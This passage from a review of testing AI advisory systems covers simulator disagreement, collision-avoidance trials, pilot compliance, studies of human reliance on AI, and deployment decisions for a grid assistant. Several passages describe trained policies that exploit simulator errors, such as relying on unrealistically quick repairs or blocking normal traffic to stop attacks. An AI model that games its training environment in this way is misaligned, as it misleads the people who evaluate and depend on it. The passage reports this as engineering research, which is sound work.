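Repeated runs of the same case also gave different results. The two simulated failures produced both safe and unsafe runs on the track, and in one passing case the closest distance ranged from 3.4 to 14.4 metres. Some of this variation came from the test equipment, since a person had to start the dummy by hand when a countdown ended. To remove that source of error, Fremont and colleagues simulated four of the track runs five more times each, using values measured on the track. The simulated car still followed a different path, turning more sharply than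 the real one, possibly because the simulator didn't fully model a slight uphill slope.

The five repeat simulations also differed from one another. The simulator was deterministic, so the variation must have come from Apollo or its connection to the simulator. A probability of failure therefore describes each case more accurately than a single verdict. One of the two failing cases was safe in two of its four track runs and the other in one of four, so a tester who ran each only once on the track could easily have dismissed either as a simulator error.

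These rates are for a 2019 version of one driving system at one intersection, and there is no reason to expect the same figures for a grid assistant. Track tests are also slow. Eight people needed half a day to set up the equipment and another half day for about 25 runs.

### Do failures carry over between simulators?

A cheaper check is to run the same case in a second simulator. In *SimFusion*, Sorokin, Dinler and colleagues (2026) ran 592 driving scenarios in both a low-fidelity simulator and a high-fidelity one. The low-fidelity simulators use simplified motion and, for one of the two driving systems, supply the true positions of obstacles instead of simulated sensor data. The verdict was the same in both simulators in 78.5% of scenarios for one driving system and 62.3% for the other.

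Almost all of this agreement was on safe scenarios. Both simulators reported a failure in only 1.7% of all scenarios, which is about 4 to 7% of those in which at least one did. When most scenarios are safe, the overall agreement rate is a poor measure of agreement on failures.

A search that relies on the fast simulator can miss failures completely. In one scenario, a slower car cuts in front of the tested car. Six searches in the fast simulator, with about 610 tests each, found no failure that the detailed simulator confirmed. Searches in the detailed simulator found an average of 129 failures in 320 tests.

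Sorokin and colleagues trained a classifier to predict whether a fast simulator and a more detailed one would agree on a scenario, and used the faster one only when agreement was likely. In the same amount of search time, this found 2.1 times as many confirmed failures as using the detailed simulator alone. The classifier still missed some failures. When the researchers took a sample of scenarios that had passed in the faster simulator and reran them in the detailed one, 20% failed in an emergency-braking task and 16% in a lane-change task. The share would probably be lower among ordinary scenarios, since the search looks for dangerous ones. The study included no real driving, so failures were confirmed only in the detailed simulator.

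Detailed simulators can also produce different results for the same scenario. *Digital Twins Are Not Monozygotic* (2020) exchanged 800 critical scenarios between two industrial simulators, PreScan and Pro-SiVIC, to test a pedestrian-detection system. The safety verdicts frequently differed, possibly because the simulators model pedestrian movement and sensors differently. *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) found that searching across several simulators is better at finding failures that don't depend on any one of them. It recommends rerunning at least the final list of failures in a second simulator.

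Rerunning a failure exactly in a more detailed simulator may be too strict a test, because a small difference in timing can turn a collision into a near miss. *Finding Failures in High-Fidelity Simulation using Adaptive Stress Testing* (Koren, Nassar and Kochenderfer, 2021) uses the failure found in a low-fidelity simulator as a starting point. The method begins the high-fidelity simulation ten steps before the end of the failing episode and trains a search algorithm to cause a failure from there. When it succeeds, the method moves the starting point four steps earlier and repeats the search, until it reaches the beginning of the episode. If five successive starting points produce no failure, it discards the original failure as an error of the low-fidelity simulator.

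The researchers tried this on a simulated car approaching a pedestrian crossing, with four kinds of difference between the simulators. The table gives the number of simulation steps needed to find one failure.

| What the detailed simulator adds | Detailed steps, direct search | Detailed steps, starting from a cheap failure | Cheap steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shorter time steps | 44,800 | 19,760 | 25,600 |
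| More precise numbers | 46,800 | 13,320 | 57,200 |
| Filtering of noisy measurements | 44,800 | 18,600 | 112,000 |
| Simulated laser scanner | 135,000 | 6,330 | 100,000 |

The method needed between 4.7% and 44.1% as many detailed steps as a direct search, but its simpler steps also take time. In the third row, it saves time only if a simpler step takes less than about a quarter as long as a detailed one. The simpler simulators of Sorokin and colleagues were only 1.8 to 4 times as fast as the detailed ones, which would not have been quite fast enough to save time in that case. In the fourth row, the method would save time even if both kinds of step took equally long.

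These experiments show that a failure found in a low-fidelity simulator can lead to one in a high-fidelity simulator, but not what share of low-fidelity failures do. Koren and colleagues also warn that some failures in a high-fidelity simulator may have no counterpart in a low-fidelity one. A search that starts from low-fidelity failures is less likely to find these, so its results would be a poor basis for estimating a failure probability.

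### When training and testing share a simulator

A second simulator matters most when engineers trained the policy in the simulator that the testers use. Let J_real(π) be the performance of policy π in the real world and e(π) the simulator's error for that policy. Its performance in the simulator is then

J_sim(π) = J_real(π) + e(π)

Training searches for the policy with the highest simulated performance, J_sim. It therefore favours policies that perform well in real operation, but also policies whose performance the simulator overestimates. Testing in the same simulator measures J_sim again, so running more episodes does not reveal the simulator's error, e(π).

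Suppose a grid simulator always restores a disconnected line after ten minutes, while real repairs sometimes take hours. One policy keeps spare capacity and survives 97% of episodes in both the simulator and reality. Another relies on quick repairs and survives 99% of episodes in the simulator but only 90% in reality. Training selects the second policy, and its measured survival rate in testing is 99%. An adversarial search doesn't expose the problem, because it can disconnect any line at the worst moment but can't keep the line out of service for longer than the simulator allows. The bounds on simulator error given earlier cover this case, but they are usually too loose to reveal the problem.

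A policy can depend on a detail of the simulation as small as which side moves first. The review *SoK* reports an experiment with defenders trained in MiniCAGE, a simulated company network in which the attacker and the defender take turns. Scores consist of penalties, so zero is the best possible result. A defender that had always moved first in training scored −17.2 under the same rule, but −72.7 when the attacker moved first. Defenders trained with the attacker moving first scored −15.8, and −21.0 when the order was changed. Because the two kinds of defender scored similarly under their own training rules, only the change of order showed that one of them was fragile. Neither order is realistic, because attackers and defenders on a real network don't take turns.

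*SoK* also examined 66 papers from 2018 to 2025 that apply reinforcement learning to cybersecurity. Two reviewers checked each paper for eleven faults and chose the milder verdict when the evidence was ambiguous. Every paper had at least two faults, and the average was 5.8. The table lists the faults that most directly affect whether a result would hold outside the simulator. It includes papers that had a fault only in part.

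| Fault | Share of papers |
|---|---|
| No clear evidence that training had reached a stable policy | 71.2% |
| Too little analysis of how results vary between training runs | 66.7% |
| Hidden information treated as if the policy could see it | 60.6% |
| Changing conditions, such as attackers' tactics, treated as fixed | 54.5% |
| Gains from the design of the task not separated from gains from learning | 50.0% |
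| Oversimplified environment | 40.9% |
| Requirements that real operation can't meet | 28.8% |

Counting partial faults makes some of these problems look more severe than they are. For example, only 18.2% of the papers had a completely oversimplified environment. Only seven of the papers concern autonomous network defence, and the others cover many kinds of security task, including writing malware and finding flaws in websites. The table is therefore better evidence about research habits in the field than about any particular defence policy.

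Oversimplified environments can greatly inflate results. In another of the review's experiments, a learned tool looked for flaws that let an attacker insert database commands into a website. It found 88.5% of the flaws in test cases without input filtering but only 41.1% in those with filtering, even though its training had included both.

### Other simulators, varied settings and recorded data

A second simulator can expose an error in the first only if it doesn't share that error. If two simulators each miss 20% of real failures independently, only 4% of failures escape both. But if both use the same faulty model of line repairs, they may miss the same 20%, and their agreement would not show that either is right. Developers therefore need to know where each simulator's models and data came from, since programs from different companies may still rely on the same equations.

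Another remedy is to vary the simulator's settings. In the grid example, testing with repair times between ten minutes and six hours would reveal the policy that relies on quick repairs. In the MiniCAGE experiment, defenders that trained with a random turn order scored −19.9 when they moved first and −28.4 when the attacker did. Their worse penalty was about 60% smaller than that of the defender that had always moved first in training, although their penalty was slightly larger when the defender moved first. Engineers can vary only what the simulator includes and what they suspect might matter, and they had no reason to vary the turn order until someone noticed that it was an assumption.

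Recorded operational data contain real sensor noise, real demand and combinations of events that no engineer would have thought of. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Katz, Moss and colleagues, 2025) reports that the designers of the collision-avoidance tests used nine months of US radar tracks to model how aircraft behave near each other. But a recording can't respond to the policy. If a grid assistant opens a line at five o'clock that the dispatcher left closed, the measurements recorded after five no longer describe what would have happened. The recording can be used to test the first recommendation, but judging its consequences requires a simulator. Recordings also contain few serious failures and become outdated. Katz and colleagues note that TCAS relied on assumptions about aircraft and traffic density that were reasonable in the 1990s but no longer hold.

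In network defence, engineers can replace parts of the simulator with real software running on virtual machines. In *Building Better Environments for Autonomous Cyber Defence*, Hicks, Bates and colleagues (2026) collected advice from a workshop of 25 specialists from universities, companies and government. They warn that policies trained in crude simulators can learn to exploit the simulators' errors and then behave poorly and unpredictably on a real network. They recommend checking that the simulator's observations, actions and state changes match those of real or emulated components. The simulator also has to model people. If the simulated attackers are too simple, training will produce a weak defender even on a perfect copy of the network, and without simulated users the defender may learn to stop attacks by blocking normal traffic.

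### How pilots respond to advice

The simulator for an advisory system also models the person who receives the advice. TCAS assumes that a pilot reacts five seconds after the first advisory and then changes the climb rate at 0.25 g. The optimisation of ACAS X allowed for random delays in the pilot's response, but in the stress tests described earlier every simulated pilot complied fully and on time.

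Real pilots often don't follow the collision-avoidance advisories that TCAS gives them. *The assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RAs, TCAS mode selection* (2022), by Michalski and Drozdowski of the European air traffic organisation EUROCONTROL, examined a year of radar recordings from the busiest part of European airspace, covering over nine million flight hours. Aircraft transmit their advisories to the ground, so the researchers could compare each advisory with what the aircraft then did. They found 1,176 first advisories that lasted at least eight seconds and could assess 1,032 of them.

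| Response | After 8 seconds | After 12 seconds | After 16 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 38% | 55% | 58% |
| Too weak | 24% | 17% | 11% |
| In the opposite direction | 34% | 17% | 11% |
| Excessive | 4% | 11% | 20% |

The standard in the first column is too strict. An aircraft in level flight needs 3.1 seconds to reach a descent of 1,500 feet per minute at the assumed acceleration, so with the five-second reaction time, even the ideal simulated pilot would narrowly miss the target at eight seconds. Many of the "opposite" responses may have been late, since most came after a TCAS instruction to level off from a climb or descent, and an aircraft that is slowing its climb is still climbing.

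Judging responses after twelve seconds is fairer, because by then the ideal pilot would have reached the required climb rate even from a descent of 1,500 feet per minute. At that point, 45% of responses were still wrong. Pilots responded correctly to only 21% of advisories to climb and 31% of those to descend, compared with about 60% of those to level off.

The timing is uncertain by up to four seconds because the radar system processes its data at that interval. The study also didn't investigate why pilots deviated. Some may have seen the other aircraft and judged that they were safe, although poor compliance was also common at high altitudes, where this explanation is less likely. *Game theoretic modeling of pilot behavior during mid-air encounters* (2011) cites an older study that also found poor compliance, with 64% of pilots moving in the right direction but too slowly or too gently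 and 23% moving in the opposite direction.

Responses to later advisories are especially important because several of the simulated near collisions with ACAS X depended on how quickly pilots responded to a reversal. The radar data contain only 29 follow-up advisories to climb or descend. Eight seconds after the advisory, the pilot's response was too weak in 14 cases and in the opposite direction in 4. The sample is small, but it gives little support to a model in which every pilot complies three seconds after the advice changes.

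A rough calculation shows how much this could matter. Katz and colleagues report simulation estimates that TCAS reduces the risk of collision by a factor of about 8 if one of the two aircraft has it, and about 62 if both have it and both pilots respond. Suppose both aircraft have TCAS, each pilot independently ignores one advisory in five, and ignoring an advisory is equivalent to having no system. Both pilots then respond in 64% of encounters, one responds in 32%, and neither does in 4%. The remaining risk, as a fraction of the risk without TCAS, is

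0.64/62 + 0.32/8 + 0.04 ≈ 0.09

TCAS would then reduce the risk by a factor of about 11 instead of 62. A pilot who flies in the opposite direction to an advisory could do more harm than one who ignores it, so the true factor could be even lower. After the 2002 mid-air collision over Überlingen, Germany, for example, investigators found that one crew had followed a controller's instruction that contradicted its TCAS advisory.

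Testers can replace the ideal pilot with responses drawn from records of pilots who used TCAS. A search could then also find failures that depend on slow or partial compliance. However, pilots might comply more often with ACAS X than they did with TCAS, because ACAS X alerts less.

### Trials and service records

ACAS X, an adviser that a computer optimised on a model, has also been through field trials, although its main component is a table of costs instead of a neural network.

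According to Katz and colleagues, the developers of the version for large aircraft first flew 279 scripted encounters in two test campaigns. They used the data to correct and validate their simulation tools, and found several performance problems. They could not use the flights to measure how often the system allows a near collision, because the crews had to keep a safe distance at all times.

A nine-month evaluation on ordinary flights across the United States then showed that the system's traffic alerts and its software for tracking other aircraft needed changes. The stress tests had covered neither traffic alerts nor sensor errors. A similar trial of TCAS had revealed problems with detecting other aircraft and led to changes in when it issues alerts.

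After deployment, authorities and airlines collect the advisories that aircraft transmit and look for patterns. These records showed that TCAS often issued unwanted alerts because its rules didn't fit the way controllers organise traffic. The developers of ACAS X used the records to reduce such alerts.

Service records provide information about alerts and pilots' responses much sooner than about collisions. Large jets collide about once in 650 million flight hours. By the 3/n rule, showing that a new system is no worse would take 1.95 billion hours without a collision, or 26 years of worldwide jet traffic at the current 75 million hours a year.

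The tests of power-grid assistants and network-defence policies described earlier have no comparable field data. Tjhay and colleagues, Pan and colleagues and the other teams worked entirely in simulators, so their results can't show how often the failures they found would occur in a control room, or how often simulated successes would hold there. The GridOptions tool could help provide field data for grids if its operator recorded which options the tool presented, which one the dispatcher chose, and what happened on the grid afterwards.

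## Studies of people who are told where an AI system fails

Pilots often deviate from TCAS advice. Adversarial tests can show where an advisory system tends to fail, and telling operators this could help them deviate in the right cases. In experiments, people have been able to learn where an AI system fails, but this knowledge improved their decisions in some tasks and not in others.

### What a test of the policy leaves out

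A user can make two opposite errors. *Over-reliance* means accepting bad advice, and *under-reliance* means rejecting good advice. Let b be the share of recommendations that are bad, a the probability that the user accepts a bad one, and r the probability that the user rejects a good one. As shares of all recommendations, the two errors are then

over-reliance = b · a

under-reliance = (1 − b) · r

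A test of the policy alone can estimate b, but it gives no information about a and r, the quantities a warning is supposed to change.

Both depend partly on how the failures are distributed, as Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) showed in *Beyond Accuracy*. In their online game, an AI called Marvin judges whether objects on an assembly line are defective. The player can accept its verdict or press a button that computes the correct answer. Accepting a correct verdict earns 4 cents, accepting a wrong one costs 16, and the button pays nothing, so accepting is worthwhile only if the chance of an error is below 20%. Players can't judge the objects themselves, so all they can do is learn which ones Marvin gets wrong, for example every small circle.

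Online workers, 25 per condition, scored higher when a single combination of two features described all of Marvin's errors than when it took two combinations. Scores generally fell as the number of visible features on the objects increased. One worker first noticed the errors on small red circles, then those on small blue ones, and only later realised that colour didn't matter.

Workers did even worse when the errors were irregular. When Marvin was wrong on 85% of the objects that fitted the rule and 15% of the others, the share of workers who made the best choice stayed near 50%. Bansal and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of learning the pattern, but the payoffs may also have contributed. At a 15% error rate, accepting earns an average of only 1 cent (0.85 × 4 − 0.15 × 16), so a cautious player who had learned the rule might still have pressed the button. The researchers also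 removed the lowest-scoring quarter of workers to exclude careless ones, which may overstate how well people learn.

Two policies with the same failure rate can therefore lead to different joint results. Knowledge of failures can also go out of date. Bansal and colleagues found in earlier work that a more accurate version of an AI can make its users perform worse if it fails in cases where they had learned to trust the old version. This matters after adversarial training, which can move a weakness elsewhere, as it did with the taxi policy described earlier.

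### Lessons from examples and rules

In *Teaching Humans When To Defer to a Classifier via Exemplars*, Mozannar, Satyanarayan and Sontag (2021) tried teaching people when to rely on an AI. They recruited 150 online workers, in groups of 50, to answer questions about short Wikipedia passages. Participants could hand any question to a simulated AI that was always right on some topics and always wrong on others.

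One group first worked through nine selected examples. After each, they saw the correct answer, the AI's answer and two contrasting cases, then wrote down a lesson. A comparison group received no teaching but could see the AI's answer before deciding whether to use it.

Overall scores were almost equal, at 58.2 out of 100 with teaching and 57.6 without. The taught group did better on questions they answered themselves (67.6 against 57.6) but worse on those they handed over to the AI (50.7 against 57.8). The AI was right on 7 of the 15 test questions, so questions handed over at random would have scored about 47. The lessons therefore hardly helped people choose what to hand over, although the comparison put the taught group at a disadvantage because only the untaught group could see the AI's answers.

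Only 25 of the 50 taught participants wrote down the right lessons, such as which topics the AI was good at. Those 25 scored 62.8, compared with 53.5 for the rest. Some of this gap may exist because people who are good at spotting patterns are also good at answering questions.

Two years later, the researchers replaced the self-written lessons with ready-made rules. In *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding*, Mozannar, Lee and colleagues (2023) used an algorithm to find groups of cases in which people should rely more or less on the AI. A language model then described each group in words. Participants either looked for traffic lights in blurred road images, with 50 people per condition, or answered multiple-choice questions.

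| Accuracy (%) | Traffic lights | Multiple-choice questions |
|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 78.5 | 52.8 |
| AI alone | 79.0 | 72.9 |
| Person with AI | 77.2 | 75.0 |
| Person with AI, after lessons | 82.6 | 74.4 |
| Person with AI, rules shown on screen | 81.4 | 69.8 |
| Person with AI, lessons and on-screen rules | 79.9 | 73.7 |

The only significant improvement over using the AI without lessons was in the traffic-light task, from 77.2% to 82.6%. On-screen rules without lessons may have worsened results in the other task, where they also added about six seconds per question.

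Every group had already received a card listing the AI's accuracy on different types of image, such as 62% for images with one to four traffic lights. The study therefore measures what lessons add to written information about the AI's weak points. People who had the card and the AI but no lessons did no better than people working alone.

Another group practised on example images with feedback but without rules, and reached 80.4%. This was 2.2 points below the group given the rules, a difference only slightly larger than its standard error of 1.9, so much of the improvement could come from practice with feedback rather than the rules.

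### Warnings beside the advice

A warning can also appear next to the advice it concerns. Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023), in *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior*, tested this with 225 online workers, 25 for each combination of task and condition. The tasks were to spot fake hotel reviews, classify satellite images and identify birds. Each person judged 30 cases. The simulated AI was right on 95% of the 20 ordinary cases, 40% of one group of five difficult cases and 20% of another group of five. In one condition, a sentence beside each difficult case stated how often the AI was right on cases of that type.

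People who had the AI and the warnings were 14 percentage points more accurate on reviews than people who had no AI (95% confidence interval 6 to 22) and 8 points more accurate on birds (0 to 16). The two groups did not differ significantly on satellite images, where people were already right about 90% of the time. The more relevant comparison is with people who had the AI but no warnings, and the overall difference between those groups was not significant in any task.

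The results for individual groups of cases help explain why. With two similar kinds of woodpecker, people who saw only the AI's answer did worse than people without an AI, but people who also saw the warning did not. The participants could tell the birds apart once they knew they had to look. In the review task, the warnings did not significantly improve results on the difficult cases. Participants who read that the AI was right 20% of the time could have been right 80% of the time by choosing the opposite answer, but apparently few did so consistently.

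A warning thus works best when the user has another way to find the right answer. Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025) note in *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right* that someone may correctly recognise that a language model will fail on a question but still not know the answer. They therefore measured how well people predicted the model's failures. Teaching improved these predictions on a task where it had not improved joint accuracy. A dispatcher is better placed than a quiz participant because, if there is time, they can check a doubtful recommendation with a grid calculation.

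Cabrera and colleagues also suggest that warnings about some cases make people rely more on the AI in the others. The added reliance helped in their experiment because the AI was right on 95% of the cases without a warning. It could be dangerous if an adversarial test missed a kind of failure, since users may take the absence of a warning as a sign of safety.

### Choosing which failures to mention

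Testers may find hundreds of failures, more than anyone can remember. Stringham and colleagues propose two measures for choosing which patterns to teach. *Coverage* is the share of the system's errors that fit the pattern. The *error ratio* is the number of wrong answers within the pattern divided by the number of right ones.

In the grid example from the first section, the assistant fails when a line trips together with a wind drop, a generator failure or both. A warning about every line trip covers 100% of the failures, but its error ratio is only 0.00118/0.00882, or 0.13, because the assistant doesn't fail on most evenings when a line trips. A warning about a line trip during a wind drop covers 85% of the failures, and the assistant fails every time the warning applies. This narrower warning gives the dispatcher a much better reason to reject the assistant's advice, but it misses the failures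 in which a line trip coincides with a generator failure without a wind drop.

Testers need the disturbance model to calculate these figures, since counts from an adversarial search don't show how often each failure occurs.

### Fewer errors of one kind, more of the other

If a study reports only how many bad recommendations people catch, people who distrust every recommendation can appear skilled. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) argues that a test must also measure how often people leave correct output alone.

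Measured rates of under-reliance and over-reliance differ widely. In a question-answering task, *Adjust for Trust* (2025) found under-reliance of about 41% and over-reliance of 35 to 37%. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), quiz teams missed 3.9% of their opportunities to benefit from the AI, and wrong advice misled them in 1.7% of the cases where they had first been right. These figures aren't directly comparable, because the tasks differ and the second study counts errors relative to the team's first answer. In the second study, over-reliance rose above 10% when several AIs agreed on a wrong answer. A dispatcher could face the same problem if two assistants received the same false measurement.

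A preregistered experiment in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) shows how an apparent improvement can come from a general change in trust. The AI was right on 75% of trials. People correctly followed or overrode it on 61.8% of trials when they saw simple advice, and on 66.9% when they also saw explanations and separate advice for each type of input. They were no better at telling good advice from bad, but they followed the AI more often. This raised their score because the AI was usually right, and following it every time would have given a score of 75%.

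Warnings can increase the number of wrong decisions. Suppose an assistant makes 10,000 recommendations, of which 200 are bad. Without a warning, dispatchers accept 80% of the bad ones and reject 5% of the good ones, making 650 wrong decisions. A general warning that the assistant sometimes fails makes them more suspicious, so they accept 50% of the bad ones and reject 10% of the good ones, making 1,080 wrong decisions.

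A specific warning might instead appear only in situations that testing has found risky. Suppose 500 recommendations are made in these situations, 160 of them bad, and the warning changes behaviour by the same amount there and not at all elsewhere.

| | No warning | General warning | Specific warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad recommendations accepted | 160 | 100 | 112 |
| Good recommendations rejected | 490 | 980 | 507 |

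The general warning leads dispatchers to accept 60 fewer bad recommendations but reject 490 more good ones. It is worthwhile only if accepting a bad recommendation does at least 8.2 times as much harm as rejecting a good one. If only 20 of the 10,000 recommendations were bad, it would have to do about 83 times as much harm. The specific warning prevents 48 errors and causes 17, so it is worthwhile even if the two kinds of error are equally harmful. If dispatchers were reassured by the absence of a warning and accepted all of the other 40 bad recommendations, the number of bad recommendations accepted would rise from 112 to 120, still well below the 160 accepted without any warning.

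Whether over-reliance or excessive caution does more harm depends on the job. *Trade-offs in Social-Norm Framings for Health Chatbots* (2025) argues that over-reliance is the more serious error for community health workers, because a wrong answer can lead to a wrong dose, while caution is usually safe. Caution is riskier on a power grid, where an overloaded line will disconnect if the dispatcher spends too long looking for an alternative.

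### Ways of presenting test findings

Researchers have tested some ways of presenting failures on people, though rarely with findings from an adversarial search.

| Form | Tested on people | Only proposed or simulated |
|---|---|---|
| Plain rules | Traffic lights, reviews, satellite images, birds, quiz questions | Grid assistants |
| Example cases | Questions about text passages | Grid assistants |
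| Maps of vulnerable inputs | | Cyber defence, grid assistants |
| Confidence signals | Computer-based decision tasks | Alarms from grid assistants |
| Practice with the system | Cancer diagnosis | Practice on failures found by an adversary |
| "What if" explanations of a policy | | Grid assistants |

The simplest way to warn people that an AI system may be wrong is to show its confidence. In *Engaging with AI* (2025), showing how certain the AI was significantly improved people's ability to rely on it when it was right and not when it was wrong, while text and visual explanations made little difference. Showing confidence is useful only if it is low when the system fails, which may not be true when the data are false.

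*Learning to run a power network with trust* (Marot, Donnot and colleagues, 2022) describes a competition that rewarded grid assistants for raising an alarm before they failed. Each alarm had to name one of three areas of the grid and used one unit of the operator's "attention budget". The budget recovered by 1.5 units per day, up to a maximum of 3, so an assistant couldn't protect its score by sounding the alarm constantly. The two best entries raised 0.63 and 0.78 alarms per day, according to Marot (2022) in *Trustworthy, robust and adaptable AI assistant for grid operations*. The competition used a formula in place of a human operator, so it tested how well assistants ration their alarms but not whether a dispatcher would respond to them correctly.

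Maps of a policy's weak regions have been tested even less. The study that mapped weak regions of the CyberStrike policy did not test the maps on users, and Tjhay and colleagues did not show dispatchers their findings about corrupted grid data. In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Policies for Power Grid Operations*, Marzari, Leofante and Marchesini (2025) propose explaining how a change in the input would alter a policy's decision, but leave this for future work.

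Aids that seem likely to help people judge an AI's output do not always help when tested. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), people checked an AI's plan for a piece of writing. Prompts that listed the plan's assumptions led to more accurate judgements than "what if" prompts, but neither kind did significantly better than no prompt. *From Use to Oversight* (2026) reports an experiment with 48 people, in which those who learned how a writing assistant worked internally accepted more of its erroneous suggestions than those who learned what it could do. This suggests that explaining how a system works is a poor substitute for telling people where it fails.

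Practice seems more promising. In *Tool and Trainer?* (2025), people who had an AI's help while learning to diagnose cancer later distinguished its right recommendations from its wrong ones better than people who had trained without it. They stayed closer to its correct advice. They also departed more often from its wrong advice when the researchers counted the AI as predicting cancer at a probability cutoff of 0.95, but another cutoff showed no difference in how often they did so.

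A grid company could give dispatchers similar practice with failures that testers have found, so that they see how each one develops and try a remedy. But if half the practice episodes contain a failure, dispatchers may expect failures far too often. Trainers would also have to include ordinary episodes and explain how rare the failures are in normal operation.

### Time pressure and rare failures

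In these experiments, people saw errors often enough to learn from them. The AI was wrong on 8 of 30 cases in the study by Cabrera and colleagues and on 8 of 15 in the first teaching experiment. The grid assistant in the invented example fails on one evening in 850, so a dispatcher who works 200 evenings a year would see a failure about once every four years. At that rate, the dispatcher can't learn the pattern from experience and may have forgotten what initial training taught about it by the time it is needed.

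The rarity of failures also means that even a dispatcher with good judgement can be wrong most of the times they reject advice. Suppose one recommendation in 850 is bad, and a dispatcher rejects 90% of the bad ones and 5% of the good ones. Only one rejection in 48 is then justified. A dispatcher who learns this may reasonably stop rejecting advice, and will then miss the next failure.

People monitor highly reliable systems poorly. *The Psychology of Learning from Machines* (2026) cites earlier automation research in which operators missed 55% of the events that a very reliable aid failed to flag, and followed the aid's wrong instructions nearly every time. People can also rely on a system too little, and *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) lists distrust after past errors as one cause.

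Whether a warning can help depends on the time available. A pilot who receives a TCAS advisory has no time to consult a list of known weaknesses. In the grid competitions, an assistant had two five-minute steps to deal with an overload. A dispatcher might manage one check in that time but probably couldn't compare several alternatives. Leyli-abadi and colleagues explain that GridOptions plans against congestion up to 24 hours ahead, which allows more time for thought. Even without a deadline, harder decisions may increase over-reliance. *Neither Replacement nor Panacea* (2026) cites several studies that link it with more challenging tasks.

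### From online workers to control rooms

Professionals don't necessarily use advice better than online workers, even though they know more. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) gave the same tutoring decisions to tutors and online workers. When the AI was right, the tutors were significantly more likely than the online workers to answer wrongly in three of the formats tested. A warning that helps an over-trusting beginner could therefore make an experienced operator reject even more of the good advice.

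Expertise can also help people find failures without being told about them. In *Towards Transparent Computational Agents for Air Traffic Control* (2026), controllers thought aloud while watching two computer agents manage simulated traffic. The display highlighted the aircraft that each agent treated as relevant. The controllers saw that one agent gave too much weight to the risk of a faster aircraft catching up with a slower one, because the difference in speed was only 12 knots. The study did not measure whether noticing such failures leads to better decisions. *A Future Capabilities Agent for Tactical Air Traffic Control* (2026) does not study how controllers override an agent's suggestions, leaving that to future work.

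Task structure is another obstacle, because rejecting a switching recommendation changes the grid that the assistant must deal with five minutes later, whereas classifying one bird has no effect on the next image. As the earlier example of partial adherence showed, a few rejections in the middle of a plan can do more harm than having no assistant, and an experiment with independent cases can't detect this.

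The finding most likely to carry over to a control room is that simple, regular failures are easier to learn than scattered ones, because it concerns memory and pattern recognition rather than a particular job. Operators there would probably also need a usable alternative to the bad advice. The measured gains, such as the 5.4 points in the traffic-light task, give no basis for predicting how many grid failures a warning would prevent.

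A grid company could measure this in its training simulator by giving some dispatchers the test findings and others only general instruction. Both groups would need to face failures described in the findings, failures missing from them, and many episodes in which the assistant is right. The company could then see whether the findings help dispatchers catch bad advice, how much good advice dispatchers reject, and whether they become less alert to failures the testers missed.

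## Using test results to decide on deployment and set operating limits

Suppose an adversarial search has found a weakness in the invented grid assistant from the first section. If a particular line trips during a wind drop, the assistant recommends splitting a substation. The split overloads a second line, which disconnects, and part of the region loses power. The grid company must now decide whether it can still deploy the assistant.

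### From finding to decision

The company's engineers first replay the episode with the same assistant, simulator version and random seeds. If the failure doesn't recur, something nobody recorded varies between runs. If it does, they move the line trip by a few minutes and change the size of the wind drop, because a failure that needs exact timing will be rarer than one that still occurs after such changes. This failure still occurs, and the engineers confirm that the substation split caused it by replacing the assistant's recommendations one at a time with the dispatcher's usual action.

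Next they check whether the failure could happen on the real grid. The real substation may have an interlock that blocks the split, or the simulator may disconnect overloaded lines sooner than the real protection equipment would. Outage records can confirm that a combination of events is possible, but they can't easily show that it is rare enough to ignore. Even if the line never tripped during a wind drop in ten years of records, or about 3,650 evenings, the 3/n rule would only put the chance below one evening in 1,200.

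The exposure depends on the disturbance model. Line trips and wind drops coincide on one evening in 1,000 if they are independent, but on one in 200 if the line is five times as likely to trip during a wind drop.

The harm depends on what would have happened without the assistant. Suppose exercises show that dispatchers working alone fail on 10% of evenings with this combination and on 0.2% of all others. If the dispatcher follows every recommendation, the assistant fails on every evening with the combination but on only 0.018% of others.

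| Failures per 100,000 evenings | Line trip and wind drop independent | Line trip five times as likely in a wind drop |
|---|---|---|
| Dispatcher alone | 210 | 249 |
| Dispatcher with unrepaired assistant | 118 | 518 |

Even with its known weakness, the assistant nearly halves the failure rate in the first column, but it doubles it in the second. These effects cancel out when about one evening in 500 is like those in the second column. The decision therefore depends on weather and outage data that the adversarial search can't provide.

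### Responses and the evidence they need

| Response | Evidence the company needs |
|---|---|
| Retraining | Tests with new adversaries, ordinary episodes and other disturbances |
| Sensor checks or redundancy | False readings sent through the real checks, including faults that affect several sensors |
| Narrower operating limits | Failure rates of the assistant and of dispatchers under the excluded conditions |
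| Runtime monitor | Rates of missed cases and false alarms |
| Fallback procedure | Timed exercises with dispatchers |
| Operator training | Trials that measure how much bad and good advice dispatchers reject |
| No deployment | The failure rate of present practice |

Retraining might remove the weakness, but the company would then need a new adversary and new random tests. For example, it would need about 7,700 random episodes without a failure to show that the retrained assistant fails on fewer than 39 evenings in 100,000.

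Sensor checks wouldn't help here because the assistant's data were correct. Where false data are the cause, the benefit of redundancy depends on whether errors occur together. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (2021), a method from the University of York, gives the example of a pedestrian detector that must be 80% accurate on each camera frame and takes a majority vote over several frames. With five frames and independent errors, the vote would be right 94% of the time, but errors can occur together because a parked van may hide a pedestrian in all five frames.

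An operating limit specifies when dispatchers should not use the assistant. Suppose dispatchers alone fail on 10% of all evenings when this line trips. If the company excludes only evenings that combine the line trip with a wind drop, failures fall from 118 to 28 per 100,000 evenings. Excluding every evening when the line trips would result in 100 failures per 100,000, because the assistant fails on only 2% of the line-trip evenings without a wind drop.

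A fallback procedure must work in the time available. In *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (2025), Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues adapt AMLAS to reinforcement learning and suggest replacing an unsafe action with a predefined safe one. A power grid may have no such action, so dispatchers would need a tested alternative that they can carry out before the overloaded line disconnects.

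Training dispatchers to recognise the bad recommendation could also help, but the company can't reliably predict how much from the experiments on warnings. If no response brings the risk below that of present practice, the company shouldn't deploy the assistant.

### How good a monitor has to be

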